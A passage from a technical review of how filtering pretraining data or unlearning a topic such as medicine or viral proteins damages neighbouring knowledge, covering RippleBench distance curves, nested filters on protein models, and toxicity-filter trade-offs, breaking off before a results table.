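The papers are harder to reconcile on token filtering. Rathi and Radford found that it spares biology better than document filtering does, but in Glarou and Jaggi's results it raised biology task loss more at every size. The token filter also did far more damage to medicine. For both kinds of filter, the rise in biology task loss was 24% to 35% of the rise in medical task loss. A fair comparison needs two filters that do equal damage to medicine, and a document filter strong enough to raise medical task loss by 3.04 might have raised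 biology task loss by more than 1.01. These rows show only that a developer who switches from document to token filtering and filters the same share of text shouldn't expect biology to improve.

### Free-response answers

Multiple-choice questions and task loss both supply the correct answer and measure how the model responds to it, but a user supplies only a question. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their largest models as chatbots and asked them common health questions from web searches. Another language model judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct.

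The models' answers show a kind of failure that a multiple-choice score can't. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the baseline described sore throats and runny noses. All three filtered models wrote about temperatures below freezing or on a cool day, because they had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" but not the medical one. A biology student using a filtered model could run into the same problem with words such as "culture" or "expression".

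Token filtering made answers three to four times less relevant and coherent. Rathi and Radford give the drop in correctness as tenfold in the main text and up to twentyfold in a figure caption. Document filtering did less damage. As a control, Rathi and Radford gave the models about 3,000 everyday instructions with the medical ones removed. They found at most a very slight decline, though this result comes from one training run.

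They didn't ask free-response questions about biology, so their chatbot results cover the filtered topic and general conversation but not the subjects in between. A developer could fill that gap by removing the answer options from the biology questions and asking for answers of one or two sentences. The judge should see the two models' answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them, and a biologist should grade a sample of the same answers to check the judge's accuracy.

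### Loss on biology and virology papers

Loss on articles is the easiest measure of neighbouring knowledge, but the result can depend on which articles are used. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest document-filtered model, loss rose 1.29 times as much on biology abstracts from bioRxiv, a site for unpublished papers, as on medical articles from PubMed. By this measure, the filter damaged biology more than medicine. When the same model was tested on questions, however, its task loss rose only about a third as much in biology as in medicine.

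One likely reason is that abstracts contain a higher proportion of technical terms than full articles do, so loss on them is more sensitive to missing vocabulary. When Roland and colleagues switched off the part of a model that had specialised in a subject, the extra loss was concentrated on a small number of the subject's terms. The developer should compare abstracts with abstracts or full articles with full articles, and report the loss on technical terms separately.

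Roland and colleagues also controlled for the format of their articles. Four specialist subjects made up 1% of their training text: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The other 99% included general scientific papers, processed in the same way as the specialist ones. Every model therefore learned what a scientific paper looks like, so a difference in loss on virology papers had to come from the virology.

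One experiment used filtered models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, trained on data that kept virology and dropped the other three subjects. As the models grew, their performance on virology and general text held steady, but they fell further behind the baseline on the dropped subjects. Virology made up only 0.25% of the text, so the result shows that a filter can preserve even a small subject.

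It was an easy case, however, because virology shares little with nuclear physics or computer code. Keeping virology while removing the rest of medicine would be a much harder test. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap heavily. They also measured only loss, so it isn't known whether their filtered models could answer virology questions as well as the baseline.

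## Grading questions by distance from the filtered topic

A single biology score can't show which subjects a medicine filter damages, because it combines them with subjects the filter barely touches. Separating subjects near medicine from subjects far from it helps a little, but the result then depends on where the developer divides them, since moving inheritance from one group to the other changes both averages.

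Most tests of knowledge removal use only two sets of questions, one on the removed topic and a general benchmark such as MMLU. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) argue in *RippleBench* that most of the collateral damage is to knowledge related to the removed topic but outside it, which neither set covers. They grade questions by distance from the topic and measure the fall in accuracy at each distance.

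### The distance curve

The calculation starts with one concept, meaning a set of related facts, such as everything about insulin. For a concept c′, the change in score is

Δ(c′) = U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′),

where θ is the original model, θ′ is the changed model and U is a score, usually accuracy on questions about c′. If c is the removed topic and d(c, c′) is the distance between the two concepts, then

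R(x) = E[Δ(c′) | d(c, c′) = x],

where E is the average. In words, take every concept at distance x from the removed topic, find how far accuracy fell on each one, and average the falls. Doing this for every x gives the distance curve, which Rinberg and colleagues call the ripple effect. If three concepts at the same distance fall by 9, 6 and 3 points, the curve stands at 6 there. It would also stand at 6 if one fell by 18 and the others not at all, so the developer should report the spread as well as the average.

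The definition allows almost any measure of distance, including asymmetric ones. For example, mould might be the fifth-closest subject to penicillin while penicillin is the fiftieth-closest to mould.

To apply the definition to a filter, the developer uses the baseline as θ and the filtered model as θ′. But the definition is for a θ′ made by altering θ, and the developer trains these two models separately. The curve will therefore include some variation between training runs, which the developer can see by plotting the same curve for two separately trained baselines. The curve can also drop below zero at large distances if the replacement text helps the filtered model answer those questions.

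### How RippleBench builds its questions

Nobody could write questions at hundreds of distances by hand, so Rinberg and colleagues automated the work. Here are their steps, with an invented example for the medicine filter:

1. Extract topics. A language model reads each question in an existing test and names the Wikipedia-style topic behind it. "Which hormone do people with type 1 diabetes inject?" might give "type 1 diabetes".
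2. Find neighbours. A search system ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to that topic. The article on insulin might come third and the one on yeast 400th.
3. Extract facts. The language model lists five to ten facts from each article, such as "insulin makes muscle cells take in glucose".
4. Write questions. The model turns the facts into five questions with four options each.
5. Test both models and average the falls at each distance.

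They applied this to WMDP-Bio, the test that O'Brien and colleagues used. Its 1,273 questions gave 584 starting topics, which led to 352,961 different questions after the neighbour search. Claude Sonnet 4 did all the extracting and writing. Each rank has about 2,600 to 2,750 questions, though the five about any one article are related.

An article can be near one starting topic and far from another, and RippleBench counts its questions at every distance where it appears. Each question appears nearly eight times on average, which blurs the curve. If insulin is third from diabetes but 700th from asthma, a 10-point fall on insulin raises the curve at both ranks. For a filter that removes a whole field, it makes more sense to count each article once, at its distance from the nearest topic in that field. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler method.

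The correct answers are also unevenly spread across the letters, with B or C correct in 82% of the questions and D in only 8%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the measured falls in score, since both models answer the same questions. That is true only if both models favour the same letters when they guess. A model that knows none of the answers would score 44% by always picking C, but 8% by always picking D. A developer building a similar test should shuffle the options.

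### Checking the questions with people

To check the pipeline, Rinberg and colleagues collected over 5,200 responses from 61 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers answered questions that a language model had rated easy from the WMDP-Bio version, and questions from a parallel set built from 100 school-level topics such as gravity and photosynthesis. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

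| Task | School topics | WMDP-Bio topics |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two topics is closer to a third | 43% | 62% |
| Answer a question with the extracted facts on display | 71% | 76% |
| Answer a question without the facts | 46% | 48% |
| Match an article to its topic | 90% | 85% |
| Match a question to its topic | 85% | 96% |

The low scores on the ranking task come partly from workers who answered "equally related" or "don't know". When one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, 85–97% of responses agreed with the search system. When both were far away, agreement fell to about chance. The ranking can therefore be used to group topics into broad bands of distance, but a difference between rank 300 and rank 310 means little.

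The facts raised accuracy by about 25 points, so the questions depend on the articles. Even with the facts, workers got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Some workers were probably careless, but some answer keys may be wrong. The workers also saw only easy questions from the WMDP-Bio set, so their results are weak evidence about the specialist ones. A developer would still need experts to check a sample from every band.

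### Curves for models edited after training

Rinberg and colleagues tested models that had learned the topic before other researchers tried to remove it by further training, a process called unlearning. None of these models was trained on filtered data, so the curves illustrate how RippleBench works but don't measure how much knowledge a model loses when its pretraining data is filtered.

The main experiment compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Earlier work had scored the same edited models on MMLU and reported only minimal loss. On RippleBench, accuracy fell most near the removed topic and, for nearly all the methods, recovered with distance. The shapes differed:

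| Method | How it removes knowledge | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the topic | Large fall nearby, then a smooth recovery |
| GradDiff | Raises loss on the topic's text relative to other text | Steep fall that persists at every distance |
| TAR | Trains the model to withstand attempts to restore the knowledge | Steep fall that persists at every distance |
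| RR | Redirects the model's internal representation of the topic | Little fall at large distances |
| PB&J | Removes internal patterns associated with the topic | Little fall at large distances |

The other three were RMU, a strengthened version of RMU, and RepNoise. Rinberg and colleagues write in their conclusion that all eight methods caused non-trivial drops in accuracy on questions far from the topic. But in their appendix, they describe the accuracy of RR and PB&J on those questions as close to the original model's.

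They then repeated the test on models from three other families: Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Because the curves were nearly identical across families, they concluded that the shape depends more on the unlearning method than on the model. The evidence is stronger for ELM than for RMU, since they list ELM for all four families but RMU only for Llama and Zephyr. They didn't repeat the test for the other six methods.

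Rinberg and colleagues also found that the edited models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles. They think the methods suppress particular wordings and leave most of the underlying knowledge intact. Part of the gap may arise because the Wikipedia questions, which Claude wrote, could be easier for any model. Comparing each model's drop from its own score before editing would remove that difference. The gap is also much smaller when they plot the results by similarity instead of rank.

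A filter isn't tuned to a set of test phrases, so it shouldn't produce the same kind of gap unless it removed pages containing the exam.

Su, Shah and Le (2026) found a similar decline with a simpler design in *PreUnlearn*. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subjects, made models unlearn 50 passages at a time, and tested the models on those passages, on others from the same subject, and on passages from different subjects. In all six combinations of model and method, the average damage to predictions fell with distance. They checked accuracy for only one combination, where it fell by 9.3 points on the removed passages, 3.6 on others from the same subject, and 2.9 on passages from different subjects. The last two figures are too close to show much about how damage declines outside the removed text.

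### The nearest results for filtered models

No published study appears to have plotted how a language model trained on filtered text performs across the full range of distances from the filtered topic. Rathi and Radford treat all of biology as a single distance, as do Glarou and Jaggi, although performance should change most within biology when the filter removes medicine.

The closest result comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia after filtering out articles labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the text. They measured loss on biology, on three related subjects (medicine, chemistry and earth science) and on general subjects such as history. To make the losses comparable, they calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

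On biology, the filtered model did only as well as a baseline trained with 5% of the compute. The figure was 93% on related subjects and 110% on general subjects. Filtering therefore made the model slightly worse on related subjects and better on general ones, which had gained training articles in place of the biology articles.

These results are averages over three training runs, which makes them more reliable than most results on filtering. But three points give only a rough curve, and the middle one averages medicine with earth science, even though medicine is much closer to biology than earth science is. The related articles also contained some biology that the filter missed, and Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter would have done more damage there. They measured only loss, not how well the models answered questions.

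### Ways to measure distance

A curve is only as good as its measure of distance. Developers can choose among several, each with its own mistakes.

| Measure | What counts as close | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Articles with similar numerical representations | Can mistake shared words for a shared subject |
| Retrieval rank | Articles near the top of a search for the topic | The same rank is closer in some fields than in others |
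| Links in a knowledge graph | Subjects connected by a few recorded relationships | Misses relationships that nobody recorded |
| Co-occurrence in the training text | Subjects that appear in the same documents | Common subjects appear alongside almost everything |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

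similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Rinberg and colleagues use it for their main charts, and their retrieval ranks come from the same embeddings, so both measures can fail to distinguish different meanings of a word.

Rinberg and colleagues' clearest example of a false match is Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used and also the name of a punk band. The closest article to the herbicide is "Agent Orange (album)". "Orange (word)" comes fifth, "Blood orange" sixth and "Orange (colour)" seventh. The album is at rank one, although Rinberg and colleagues describe false matches as a problem at far ranks. If a fifth of the articles in the nearest band are false matches and scores on them don't change, a 10-point fall on the rest appears as an 8-point fall across the band. Someone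 should read the titles in the nearest band before the developer writes any questions.

Ranks are also hard to compare across topics because some fields have more articles than others. The 400th-closest article to influenza may still be about viruses, while the 50th-closest article to the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off topic. Similarity scores are easier to compare.

A knowledge graph is a database of relationships, such as "the pancreas produces insulin", and distance is the number of links between two subjects. This avoids the album problem because the herbicide and the album have separate entries. But two subjects can be unlinked in the database and still appear together constantly in the training text. A general entry such as "human" can also put thousands of unrelated subjects within two links of each other. *GONE* (2026), a study of unlearning based on knowledge graphs,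 distinguished links in the graph from similarity inside the model, and found that similarity inside the model strongly predicted which retained facts changed.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also reports that the edited model's answers worsened more on retained examples whose representations were closer to those of the removed set. To use this measure for a filter, the developer should take the representations from the baseline model, since the filtered model hasn't learned enough medicine to represent it well.

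Su and colleagues tested how well distance predicts damage before any unlearning takes place. Of 80 text features, the strongest predictor was the distance between the average embeddings of the removed and tested passages. In a check on Llama, predictions from average embeddings alone had rank correlations of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.60 with the actual damage under three unlearning methods. With all the features, the correlations were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. Embeddings are therefore a reasonable starting point, but for two of the three methods they miss useful information, such as differences in length and vocabulary.

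Unlearning can affect questions that share wording with the removed material, even when the subjects are unrelated. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which unlearning did the most damage to questions with similar wording. Removing "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", about an Italian historian, could affect "When was Donald Trump born?". In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), researchers made models forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". One method had trained the model to reply "No idea" about the disaster, and "No" appeared in six of its ten answers, but in only two when "challenger" was in lower case.

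A pretraining filter shouldn't cause this kind of mistake, because it doesn't train a model to refuse particular questions. But a keyword blocklist does match words. If it removes pages on computer viruses, the damage will appear in computing, which is far from medicine, and will be hard to see in an average over hundreds of distant subjects.

Measuring co-occurrence in the training text would catch this. For each subject, the developer can count how many documents also contain medical terms, or measure the share of documents that the filter removed. The share removed is closer to the cause of the damage, but it depends on the filter. Under a different filter, computer viruses might move from the near end of the curve to the far end, so the developer couldn't compare the two filters on the same scale.

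It is sensible to set the bands by embedding similarity, correct them by hand, and plot the drops in score twice, first against band and then against the share of text removed. If scores on computer viruses drop sharply and the filter removed most of the text about them, the second plot will help explain a drop that would look like noise in the first.

### A five-band curve for the medicine filter

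The following comparison of two medicine filters is invented. An article's distance is its rank in closeness to the nearest medical topic, after people have removed false neighbours. The baseline score is 50% in every band to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Distance | Example subjects | Questions in the overall test | Baseline | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Symptoms and treatments | 500 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
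| 1–50 | Cell signalling, epidemiology | 200 | 50.0% | 43.0% | 48.5% |
| 51–250 | Inheritance, early development | 300 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| 251–500 | Yeast, plants, ecology | 500 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.4% |
| Over 500 | Law, history, computing | 8,500 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| All | | 10,000 | 50.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |

The model loses 126 correct answers with each filter, 100 of them on medicine. The other 26 are collateral loss. With filter A, all 26 are in the three bands nearest to medicine, and the curve falls from 20 for medicine to 7, 2.3, 1 and 0. With filter B, 17 of the 26 are in law, history and computing, and the curve after medicine is almost level at 1.5, 1, 0.6 and 0.2.

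Filter B is the better choice for a biology tutor, even though the two models score the same overall and on medicine. The two curves may also have different causes. Filter A's drops are close to those predicted earlier from the sampled text, which is consistent with a filter that removed too much writing about hormones and disease rates. Filter B's low, level curve could come from less varied training text or an unlucky training run, and the control models would help distinguish between these.

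The overall test couldn't establish either shape, because reliably detecting a 7-point fall takes about 470 questions and the test has only 200 in the nearest band. The developer would need to write more questions for the middle bands and report each band separately, since adding the new questions to the overall score would change what that score measures.

### When difficulty looks like distance

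The invented baseline scored 50% in every band, but a real one won't. Questions near the topic may be easy textbook questions while those further away are obscure, and a model's score can fall more where it starts further above guessing. In the next invented example, the model loses exactly a fifth of its knowledge at every distance, and so a fifth of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

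| Distance | Baseline | Filtered model | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 85% | 73% | 12 |
| 51–250 | 65% | 57% | 8 |
| 251–500 | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| Over 500 | 30% | 29% | 1 |

The falls shrink with distance entirely because of the baseline's scores, so they are not evidence that damage declines with distance. Baseline scores can just as easily hide a real decline. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, the baseline might score 35% on the nearest questions because they are so hard, and 85% on distant ones. If filtering removes 60% of the model's knowledge on the nearest questions and 10% on the distant ones, both scores fall by 6 points and the curve looks flat.

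Something like this happened in the filtered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, where distance followed biological classification. The filter had the largest effect on a group of viruses dominated by the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, not on the narrowest group. In the larger models, predictions generally worsened more for families with a better baseline.

Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the curves in RippleBench. The original Llama model scored consistently well at all distances, and the human workers' accuracy didn't change much with distance either.

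A developer can avoid the problem by choosing questions so that a third model of similar strength scores about the same in every band. The facts tested should also be about equally common in the training text. If the bands still differ, dividing each fall in score by the baseline's margin over guessing gives the share of knowledge lost, which is 20% in every row of the last table. This correction is unreliable when the baseline score is close to guessing. With a baseline score of 30%, an error of one point in the fall changes the estimated share by 20 percentage points.

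## Comparing filters of increasing width

A distance curve shows where a filtered model lost knowledge, but not which removed documents caused the loss. A medicine filter removes articles on drugs, kidneys and the immune system at once. If the model then does worse on cell signalling, any of those removals could be the cause, and the developer doesn't know which part of the filter to relax.

A developer can train several models with nested filters. The first filter removes only the core of the topic, and each wider one removes everything the previous filter did plus another layer. The developer then tests every model on each layer separately, using questions or documents about that layer alone, which form a test shell.

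### Reading the results of nested filters

The table shows invented results for three medicine filters, given as the drop in accuracy from the baseline in percentage points. The narrow filter removes text on diseases and treatments, the medium one also removes human physiology, and the wide one removes all of that plus cell signalling.

| Test shell | Narrow filter | Medium filter | Wide filter |
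|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases and treatments | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Human physiology | 4 | 14 | 15 |
| Cell signalling | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Plants and ecology | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find the effect of removing one layer, the developer subtracts neighbouring columns:

effect of layer k on shell j = fall on shell j under filter k − fall on shell j under filter k − 1.

Accuracy on cell signalling falls by 5 points under the medium filter. It falls by 1 point under the narrow filter, so the other 4 come from removing physiology, even though the medium filter kept the articles on cell signalling itself. A developer with only the medium model would see the 5-point drop and have to guess at the cause. The table also helps with choosing a filter, since it shows that moving from narrow to medium removes 2 more points of ability on treatments but also 4 more points on cell signalling.

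The subtraction can mislead when two layers contain the same facts. If pages on diabetes treatment and pages on physiology both explain insulin, removing the treatment pages has little effect on accuracy because the physiology pages remain. Accuracy falls only when both are removed, and the whole drop is then attributed to the physiology pages because they were removed second. Training one more model with the treatment pages but without the physiology pages would reveal the overlap.

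Wider filters also remove more text, so the widest one needs its own control model, trained with the same amount of text removed at random. Each effect is a difference between two training runs, so small differences between columns are unreliable without repeated runs.

### Nested filters for protein models

The fullest published use of this design is on proteins instead of text. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, from the rest of the chain. Maiwald and colleagues trained these models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the architecture of the widely used ESM-2 family. They wanted the models to do badly on viral proteins and normally on everything else.

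The study defined six nested tiers using public databases of viruses and their hosts, and used the four widest as filters. The test shell for each tier contains proteins in that tier but in no narrower one.

| Tier | Proteins in the tier | Sequences removed | Share of corpus | Proteins in the test shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Influenza A | Not used as a filter | | 273 |
| 4 | Human viruses on biosecurity control lists | Not used as a filter | | 493 |
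| 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% | 1,461 |
| 2 | Virus families that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus | 130,503 | 0.26% | 1,472 |
| 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% | 1,462 |
| 0 | All viruses and proteins that resemble theirs | 2,363,337 | 4.77% | None |

They also tested 3,000 non-viral proteins. They removed training sequences that closely matched the test proteins, to keep models from scoring well by memorizing near copies. They trained every model for the same number of steps.

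The loss here is the same cross-entropy as for text, except that the evaluator hides one amino acid at a time and checks how much probability the model gives to the hidden one. In a second test, Maiwald and colleagues had the models rank mutations by how well the altered protein should work, then compared the rankings with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

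The next table compares filtered models with unfiltered models of the same size on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Rise in loss, tier 1 filter | Further rise, tier 0 filter | Change in rank correlation for mutations, tier 1 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
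| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The drop of 0.124 is large for these models, which aren't good at viral mutations to begin with. On a subset of 18 viral experiments, the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model averaged only about 0.26. (One table caption in the paper gives the sign for loss the wrong way round, but the rest of the paper makes clear that filtering made viral loss worse.)

The tier 1 filter changed loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 at any size, which is within the team's 0.02 margin for equivalence to zero. Rank correlation for non-viral mutations changed by less than 0.009.

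A third test, predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, gave a similar result. The team matched the viral and non-viral proteins by length and by the size of the complexes they form, so the two groups were more alike than in most such comparisons. At 650 million parameters, precision on viral proteins fell by 0.4 points under the narrowest filter and 3.6 under the widest. On non-viral proteins, it changed by between −0.6 and +0.7 points.

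### Which removal caused which loss

At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised average viral loss by 0.102. The widest removed 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss by 0.161, about 1.6 times as much, so most of the increase came from removing the first 0.11% of the corpus.

The narrower filters mainly reduced performance on the virus families they removed. Performance also fell on some families that stayed in the training data, but most of these had few test proteins, so their estimates are noisy. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove one group of viruses and keep the rest.

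The shells add detail that the average leaves out:

| Test shell | Rise in loss, tier 1 filter | Share of the total rise | Extra loss, tier 0 compared with tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% | 0.007 |
| Other human viruses on control lists | 0.070 | 5.3% | 0.015 |
| Other families that infect humans | 0.361 | 81.6% | 0.098 |
| Other families that infect organisms with a cell nucleus | 0.027 | 6.2% | 0.038 |
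| Viruses that infect bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 0.029 | 6.5% | 0.068 |

In the bottom row, removing all viruses raised the loss by 0.029, and going from the narrowest filter to the widest raised it by 0.068. Since the narrowest filter kept these viruses and probably had little effect on them, roughly 0.04 of the 0.068 must come from the final layer, the proteins that resemble viral ones. Removing these lookalikes therefore seems to have done at least as much damage as removing the viruses, which a single filtered model couldn't have shown.

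The evidence on collateral loss is also weakest for this final layer. It contains about 1.9 million proteins that resemble viral ones but don't carry a viral label, the nearest thing in the study to neighbouring knowledge. None of the five test shells covers it. In a larger test at 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues counted these proteins as non-viral, and the widest filter raised average non-viral loss by 0.002. But the lookalikes make up only about 4% of the corpus. If they make up a similar share of the test, their loss could have risen by 0.05 with no change in the other 96%, or by more if the others improved slightly. A sixth test shell containing these proteins would measure their loss directly, without any new training.

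### An average over the filtered topic can mislead too

The protein results show that averages can hide uneven effects on the filtered topic, as well as on the knowledge a developer wants to keep. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained with all viruses removed, Retroviridae accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test proteins. The next largest contributor, Picornaviridae, accounted for under 7%.

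Retroviridae supplied 926 of the 5,161 viral test proteins, or 18%. These figures imply that loss rose by roughly 0.75 on Retroviridae proteins and about 0.05 on all other viral proteins, so the published average increase of 0.173 doesn't describe either group. The filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about half as much probability as the unfiltered model did for Retroviridae, and about 95% as much for the rest.

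The average also depends on the mix of test proteins. If Retroviridae had made up 5% of them instead of 18%, the same two models would have shown an average rise of about 0.08. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so its scores had the most room to fall.

A medicine filter could produce the same pattern. Suppose accuracy on medical questions falls by 12 points on average. The filter may have removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of heart disease but little of its knowledge of skin conditions, perhaps because the blocklist contained few terms for skin. A developer who compares the 12-point fall with a 2-point fall in biology might conclude that the filter is well targeted, even though it missed a whole branch of medicine. Reporting accuracy separately for each specialty would reveal the gap, provided the baseline model scored high enough in each one for a loss to show.

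### How far to trust the protein results

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once, so their statistical tests measure variation between proteins, not between training runs. The 8-million-parameter model's viral loss rose by 0.006, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻³⁵, but non-viral loss moved by up to 0.008 elsewhere in the study, and a different seed could easily produce a change as small as 0.006. That change is also well inside the 0.02 margin used for non-viral proteins, so by the same standard, the filter had no meaningful effect on viral proteins at this size either.

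Random seeds are a poor explanation for the larger effects, because viral loss rose more at each larger model size and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped. On the larger test, the gap for the widest filter at 650 million parameters grew from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, so longer training would probably have widened the gap further.

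Text may not separate so neatly. A protein usually has one known source organism, and the team could look up its virus family in a database. A web page on insulin may cover cells, diet, diabetes and the history of a drug company. A text filter can only estimate a page's subject, and removing the page also removes material on its other subjects. The finding that damage stayed mostly within the removed families may therefore be close to a best case.

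### A weak and a strict filter on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues provide a smaller example with text, using two Wikipedia filters. The weaker filter, used for the rough distance curve above, removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, because these often contain some biology. The table gives the share of the baseline's training compute that would produce the same loss as the filtered model, so figures below 100% mean that filtering made the model worse.

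| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 93% | 33% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 110% | 115% |

The weak filter kept the articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, so the fall to 93% in those subjects comes from losing biology articles. The further fall to 33% comes from removing the articles on the three subjects themselves. The strict filter reduced the figure for biology only from 5% to 4%, which does not justify the further loss in the other subjects if the developer wanted to remove biology alone.

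Both filtered models beat the baseline on general subjects, and the strict one did better than the weak one. The general test contains only subjects that gained articles in place of the removed ones, so the stricter filter gave the model more training on those subjects. General loss therefore improved as the damage to chemistry and medicine grew. A developer who looked only at general loss would miss that damage and conclude that filtering had improved the model and that the stricter filter was better.

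The figures above 100% are less certain than the others because Shilov and colleagues estimated compute from a curve fitted to four unfiltered models, none larger than the filtered ones. They found similar trends when they repeated the experiment with military articles as the topic and history, biography and transport as the neighbours.

Two filters still leave a large gap, because the strict one removed three subjects at once. An intermediate filter could remove biology and medicine but keep the other two subjects. Testing each subject separately would then show how much performance in chemistry depends on medical articles.

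### Widening a filter by its threshold

A developer can also widen a filter by lowering the classifier's threshold. Rathi and Radford did this with 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and plotted each model's loss on medicine against its loss on biology.

By testing each filter at several settings, the developer can compare two filters at the settings where they reduce the model's performance in medicine equally. Glarou and Jaggi used only one setting per filter, so their results don't allow this comparison.

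But varying the threshold doesn't show which subject caused the loss. Lowering it also removes documents the classifier scored slightly lower, which could include physiology, veterinary science and hospital news all at once. To diagnose a loss, it is better to define the layers by subject and keep thresholds for choosing how strict the filter should be.

### What small models can stand in for

Every width needs its own pretraining run, so the full design is practical mainly when the final model is small or specialised. Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 models in all, but used only the two widest filters at 3 billion parameters. Models of that size needed about four times as much compute per token as those with 650 million parameters.

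For larger models, the developer can test the filter widths on small versions first. If training tokens shrink in proportion to parameters, a model a tenth of the size takes a hundredth of the compute. Training a baseline and three filtered models at that size, with three seeds each, would use about 12% of the compute of one full-size run.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether small models respond to changes in training data as larger ones do. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets. Across the datasets, the losses of 57-million-parameter models generally rose and fell with those of 760-million-parameter models, although the small models used 175 times less compute. On some tests this held even when the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. The match was weaker for 40-million-parameter models on two question-answering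 tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The TriviaQA result is relevant here because a test of neighbouring biology would also measure factual knowledge.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that small models' loss on generic text poorly predicts later test scores. Khaddaj and colleagues measured loss on the test material itself. For nested filters, the equivalent is to measure loss on each shell.

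The learning rate, which controls how far each batch of text moves a model's parameters, also affects how closely small models' rankings of datasets match those of large models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the rank correlations were below 0.75 when the small models were trained with standard learning rates, and above 0.92 with much lower ones. Both studies compared whole datasets or recipes. Two neighbouring filters may leave more than 95% of the text the same, so they could be harder to rank with small models.

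Small models are a poor guide to the size of an effect in larger ones. In the protein study, the rise in viral loss was nearly 30 times as large at 3 billion parameters as at 8 million. Removing the lookalike proteins made no detectable difference to viral loss at 8 and 35 million parameters, but at 3 billion it added 0.086, half as much again as removing the viruses alone. A team that had tested only the two smallest sizes would have concluded that removing the lookalikes didn't matter.

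The small runs are therefore most useful for deciding which filter widths to test at full size. If a small model does much worse on cell signalling when the filter removes physiology, the developer has good reason to narrow the filter before training a larger model. If it does no worse, the developer should still test removing physiology at full size.

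## Testing whether the model still recognises harm

A model can keep all its knowledge of biology and still lose the ability to recognise harm. For example, a model trained on data with medicine filtered out might correctly answer every biology question about honey and still approve a forum post that recommends a spoonful to help a baby sleep, because it never learned that honey can give a baby botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning.

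Rathi and Radford saw this kind of ignorance in their chatbots. When they asked how adults usually get botulism, the baseline model's answer described contaminated food. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

A model must tell harmful text from harmless text on the same subject to moderate posts, triage messages by urgency, and refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It learns this distinction from examples of both kinds. A toxicity filter removes insults and leaves polite conversation, so the model sees mostly harmless examples.

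### Toxicity filters and toxicity detection

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained on less toxic text get worse at identifying toxic text. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources. Perspective, a classifier trained on forum comments, scored each document from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. They removed documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model for each of five thresholds. They also tried a filter that removed any document containing a word from a list of obscenities, and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

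For each of three datasets, they then trained every finished model on labelled examples and tested it on unseen ones. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, including implied ones. ToxiGen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups. DynaHate contains hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers, and they tested the models on its third and fourth rounds separately.

The score is AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for C4.

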